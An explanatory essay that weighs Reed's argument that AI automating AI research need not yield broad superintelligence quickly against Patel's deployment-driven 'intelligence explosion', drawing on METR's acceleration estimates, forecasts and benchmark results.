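Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that broad superintelligence would quickly follow. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An isolated AI that improved itself against tests would get better at the tests and seem to be approaching superintelligence, but the gains would not carry over to the world outside. His argument has five steps:

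1. Most skills can be learned only through practice.
2. For most tasks, companies do not have data that a model could practise on.
3. Learning more from each example does not help where there are no examples.
4. Simulations and synthetic data cannot fill the gap.
5. In most fields other than programming, the necessary data will therefore come only from deploying AI across the economy.

The best support for the claim about practice is that models' abilities are so uneven. Reed points to models that outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and lose at noughts and crosses. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI developers. One of its engineers spends about a week building each task, which fixes a single failure in a leading model. If skills spread easily from one field to another, developers wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time.

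But some skills do transfer between fields, such as planning, checking one's own work and recovering from mistakes. These are useful in nearly every job, and a model can practise them on code. Reed replies that he has seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning produces such broad gains. How far skills transfer is probably the most important disagreement in the debate, because a model needs much less data from each field if they transfer well.

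Reed argues that data is short because most writing about a job describes the work without recording it. He compares training on such text to teaching AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing it, from commentary instead of games. The web has plenty of articles on how to chase late invoices, but few records of which letter a shop sent and when the customer paid. Programming is different because the code people have put online is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, reaching AI's current coding ability would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks AI is in that position now for most other jobs.

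Companies have other ways to get such data, though. They already pay experts to write examples, and their own staff use their models for programming and for some legal, marketing and communications work. Reed concedes that a company could go further, for instance by building factories and hiring workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but he says this would still be slow and expensive. The possibility still weakens his conclusion, because a company that recreated part of the economy could collect real-world data without having many customers.

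His third step concerns sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from each example. Making a model a thousand times more efficient doesn't help in a field with no examples. Reed also cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute most past gains in efficiency to better data rather than better algorithms.

But a new employee also starts with no experience of the job and learns it in months, so an AI that learned as quickly would need only a short time in each field. In a comment on Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ calculations. He expected AI companies to soon be using 10²⁷ for a single training run. If a model could learn as efficiently as a person, one such run would be enough for about 3,300 lifetimes of learning. However, Greenblatt thought AI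 would probably automate AI research before it matched the best human learners.

Reed replies that researchers shut in a data centre could not tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This is one of his weaker points, because a laboratory could keep some games, programming languages and scientific datasets out of training, then measure how fast a model learns each of them. But most of these tests have clear scores, and an algorithm that learns quickly from a score may still learn little from a customer who stops ordering without explaining why.

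Reed gives two reasons why simulation cannot supply the missing practice. The first is that an AI may be unable to tell whether it has improved. He says that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. If graders make this many mistakes about code, they will probably do worse at judging a plan to win an election.

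Reed's other reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want by what they choose, so some facts about a market don't exist until somebody offers the product. Reed compares this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but the plan is useless about five minutes after the other players start making their own choices.

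However, a simulation can help without being accurate. People made better purchases with a shopping assistant that had trained on simulated results, and training with simulated customers made one model's product descriptions more persuasive to real customers. Both experiments involved familiar choices, which a simulator can predict from what people have written. The case for simulation is therefore strongest for small changes to situations that people have often described, while Reed's argument applies most strongly to new things.

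Even if every step of the argument holds, its conclusion is only about how fast AI will advance. Reed doesn't think superintelligence is impossible, and he expects the world to look far from normal in 50 years. The wait for deployment might also be short, since more than a billion people already use AI. An AI that surpassed people only at AI research, computer hacking and persuasion could also change the world a great deal, even if it managed a Fortune 500 company poorly.

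Reed's argument builds on an older one about delay. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's suggestion that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. A self-driving car has to fail in real use before it can learn from those failures, which takes time. People may also refuse to be test subjects while the developer fixes the faults.

### Patel's broadly deployed intelligence explosion

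Patel's June 2025 essay also treats work in the economy as a source of ability, but it leads him to expect a sudden rise. Human employees can't copy what they have learned into each other's heads, whereas copies of one model can share it. The process he has in mind goes like this:

1. A developer finds a way for a model to learn on the job as a person does.
2. Companies put copies of the model to work in many different jobs.
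3. The developer combines what the copies have learned.
4. Every copy can then do every job.

Patel calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Such a model might become a superintelligence in practice without further improvement in its algorithms.

If 10,000 copies of an AI system each work for one week, together they gain about 200 working years of experience, or five full human careers. Many copies would learn the same lessons, so the useful total would be smaller.

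Patel thought the first step was still years away when he wrote the essay. He had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated their work five out of ten. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs of corrections, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. He gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. If progress stopped in 2025, he expected AI to replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

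Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, disagreed. Transformer quotes his view that models could have "a transformational impact" even if they never learned continually. In his reply to Patel, he argued that people had put far less effort into training AI for particular jobs than employers put into training staff. He suggested that Patel could give a model a large set of his past edits, along with special tools, and rerun it from the same starting point as often as he liked. Mowshowitz also thought a long task such as preparing taxes breaks down into small steps that somebody can check. He was inclined to bet that both of Patel's milestones would come sooner.

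Later research partly supports Mowshowitz. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that records of past attempts helped a model more than updating its weights did. So a model can become much more useful at a job without the kind of continual learning Patel wants. But Mowshowitz's remedy requires someone to pick good examples, and for many jobs that means finding out which past work succeeded. He was also mainly disputing how soon AI would be useful, and his reply does little to weaken Patel's point about pooling.

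Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agreed with much of Patel's essay but gave a 50% chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. He expected AI to speed up AI research first, so a discovery that might otherwise come in 2032 would arrive within months. In *AI 2027*, the group's scenario, developers gradually approach human-like learning by retraining a model on its recent work, first every week and then every day. Cursor has since updated Composer this way several times a day, though only for programming.

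If Kokotajlo is right, labs could discover how to make a model learn on the job, and deployment could then provide the experience it learns from. Reed would still expect collecting that experience to take years, while Kokotajlo would expect better algorithms to make much of it unnecessary.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The strongest evidence for rapid progress inside a laboratory is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They found that Anthropic's models had gained on an index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval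 of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The pace rose by 0.9 times the old rate, so AI alone would have raised it by about 0.7, to about 1.7 times the old rate. These figures are uncertain. When METR included other developers' models, the estimated acceleration was only 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

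This evidence fits both views. Reed expects AI to speed up AI research and disputes only what follows from that. The index covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely it tracks ability in the wider world. Benchmark scores also can't be used to separate the improvement that came from research from the improvement that came from users' data.

A smaller experiment has the same limitation. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. But anyone can time a script, so this is the kind of task Reed expects AI to master without deployment.

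Models did less well when METR tested their judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's usual set. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

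This supports Reed, because the models did worst where success is hard to check. It also counts against the forecast that laboratories will soon automate research, since choosing what to research takes judgement too, and the results of that choice may take a long time to appear.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. It defines this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

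They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| The group's main model, adjusted to match a 1.7-times acceleration | February 2027 |
| Trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much staff say AI raises their productivity | Mid-2028 |

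The methods share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among four independent forecasts would be. The group's record is also mixed. Three months earlier, it had given so large an acceleration by November less than a 4% chance, even in its most aggressive forecast. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the original scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress was only about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

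All four methods concern AI research. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would be consistent with Reed's argument, but AI that beat top experts in almost every field a few months later would refute it. The group has much less evidence for that second step. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also reports a large update, raising the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. The main reason was progress on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources, which again fits both views.

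Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. By late November, however, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

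The October report is evidence against the fastest forecasts of automated research. It has little bearing on Reed's argument, which concerns what happens after automation succeeds. The report also contains no sign that an enormous number of users had set off the explosion Patel forecast, but he forecast it only for a model that can learn on the job.

### Results in mathematics and freelance work

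AI has gone well beyond existing human knowledge in mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, Anthropic's Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

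None of this required users to try out the answers. It still fits Reed's view that models do best when the work is text that can be checked, because a proof is text, like code, and a mathematician or a program can check it. But mathematics is now a second large exception alongside programming, and each new exception leaves fewer fields in which AI has to wait for users to try its answers.

Progress on the Remote Labor Index is harder for Reed to explain. The benchmark gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

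Freelance projects include many kinds of work besides programming, and the quality of a design or animation is partly a matter of taste. If the gain came mostly from research inside laboratories, AI is acquiring these skills much faster than Reed's argument suggests.

The result can be reconciled with his view. Developers may have paid professionals to create similar projects for AI to practice on, in which case the gain would have come from data that companies bought. Some of the gain may also have come from deployment, since many people were giving AI real work during those thirteen months. And freelance projects usually start with a written brief and end with a file that a judge can inspect. The index doesn't measure whether an AI could find the client, agree on the brief or produce an advertisement that increases sales.

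The rise is therefore moderate evidence against Reed's claim that AI systems can learn most skills outside programming only once they are deployed. It is less relevant to long projects with unclear goals, such as running a company, where the result depends on how other people respond.

### What each view predicts

If deployment is essential, progress in a field will depend on how soon results arrive there. Suppose that mastering a skill takes 20 rounds of acting, seeing the result and updating the model:

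| How soon the result arrives | Time for 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Five hours, as in Composer's training cycle | About 4 days |
| 30 days, as with a typical invoice | 20 months |
| One year, as with many medical treatments | 20 years |

Having more users makes each round of learning from deployment more informative but no shorter. Simulations and early signs of success could shorten the wait for results, though they would introduce some errors. If laboratories can teach AI systems what they need without deployment, progress should differ much less between fields. A superhuman AI researcher might find ways to learn medicine or business from existing records, and the remaining fields could then follow programming within a year or so.

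The views also differ on how much warning the public would get. The public may see almost none of the progress made inside a laboratory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's released models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration is clear only when METR includes models the company had not released.

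Companies' disclosures may not help much either. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document called a factor above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

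Learning through deployment would be easier to notice, because customers would see their assistants improve. Patel expects plenty of warning, since companies will want to release early, imperfect versions of continual learning. But each customer would see only part of the process, and the pooled logs would be as private as a laboratory's experiments. Outsiders could therefore know that AI was getting better at many jobs without knowing how fast.

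Reed infers that AI policy may focus too much on the use of AI inside laboratories. It would be risky for a government to act on this yet, because the evidence so far does not rule out that he is wrong. If he is, the most important developments could happen inside laboratories after regulators had stopped monitoring them.

If companies need experience from deployment to improve their models, they would also be under pressure to release them early, when they are less reliable and less thoroughly tested, and to offer low prices to customers willing to put up with mistakes. Public reluctance to be test subjects would give companies a reason to hold models back, especially in medicine or transport.

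If the main gains come from automated research, a company may do better to keep its best model for its own researchers. Releasing the model uses chips that could run experiments and lets competitors copy its answers. Anthropic used Mythos internally for four months before releasing it, which looks more like this strategy, though safety testing or a shortage of chips could also explain the delay.

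If Reed is right, organisations with detailed records of real work will have more bargaining power. He cites Ukraine, which is already using its data as leverage, and thinks Europe could do the same with its long record of science and industry. How much an organisation can demand will depend on who else has similar records. Thousands of accounting firms know when customers pay their invoices, so if one refuses to share its records, an AI company can go to another. An army that knows how a new drone performed in a current war can demand more, because very few others have that information.

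Once a developer has trained a model on an organisation's records, the organisation has little left to withhold, so it would keep more bargaining power by selling new results as they arrive. AI companies could also avoid negotiating by holding the data themselves. Reed suggests that they might enter one industry at a time and run whole businesses. A developer that owned a bookkeeping firm, for instance, would see the clients' payments without asking another company.

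The opposing view is that this power would fade quickly, because an AI that could learn a trade from a few examples would need little from any single company. If it could simulate the trade well, it would need nothing from any of them.

### Observations that would tell the views apart

Further gains in programming and mathematics can't settle the question, since both views predict them. Fields with quick, recorded outcomes should improve faster if deployment matters, but many of them are also easy to practise in a laboratory. The most informative fields are those where results arrive quickly but depend on how people react:

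| Work | When the result is known | Can a laboratory check it alone? | If laboratories are enough | If deployment is essential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software faults | Minutes | Mostly | Fast progress | Fast progress |
| Settling customer complaints | Days | No | Fast progress, even without companies' records | Fast progress only for developers with the records |
| Getting invoices paid | Weeks | No | Fast progress, even without payment data | Steady progress where accounts are connected |
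| Setting a company's strategy | Years | No | Fast progress soon after AI automates research | Slow progress for many years |

Several other observations would help:

- A new model does expert work in an unfamiliar field on the day of its release, as measured by real results, although its developer had no records of people doing that work. This would be strong evidence against Reed.
- A company automates AI research, and a year or two later its models have barely improved at work with slow or unclear results. This would support Reed, provided that the company had tried to improve them.
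- Benchmark scores keep accelerating, but software maintainers don't accept a larger share of AI-written code and clients don't give AI more repeat business. This is what Reed means by a Goodhart singularity.
- A model that learns on the job improves quickly in many fields while its developer leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. Patel's explosion requires this.
- AI companies pay much more for operational records, or buy ordinary businesses in order to get them. This would show what the companies believe, though they could be wrong.

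A developer could test the question more directly by training two copies of a model with the same algorithms and computing power, one on data from deployment and the other on an equal amount of expert-written data. It could then randomly assign customers in several fields to the two copies and compare the results. If Reed's argument is right, the copy trained on deployment data will do much better in sales or negotiation and only slightly better in mathematics. If the copies do equally well in every field, deployment is at most a cheaper way to get data that a laboratory could buy.
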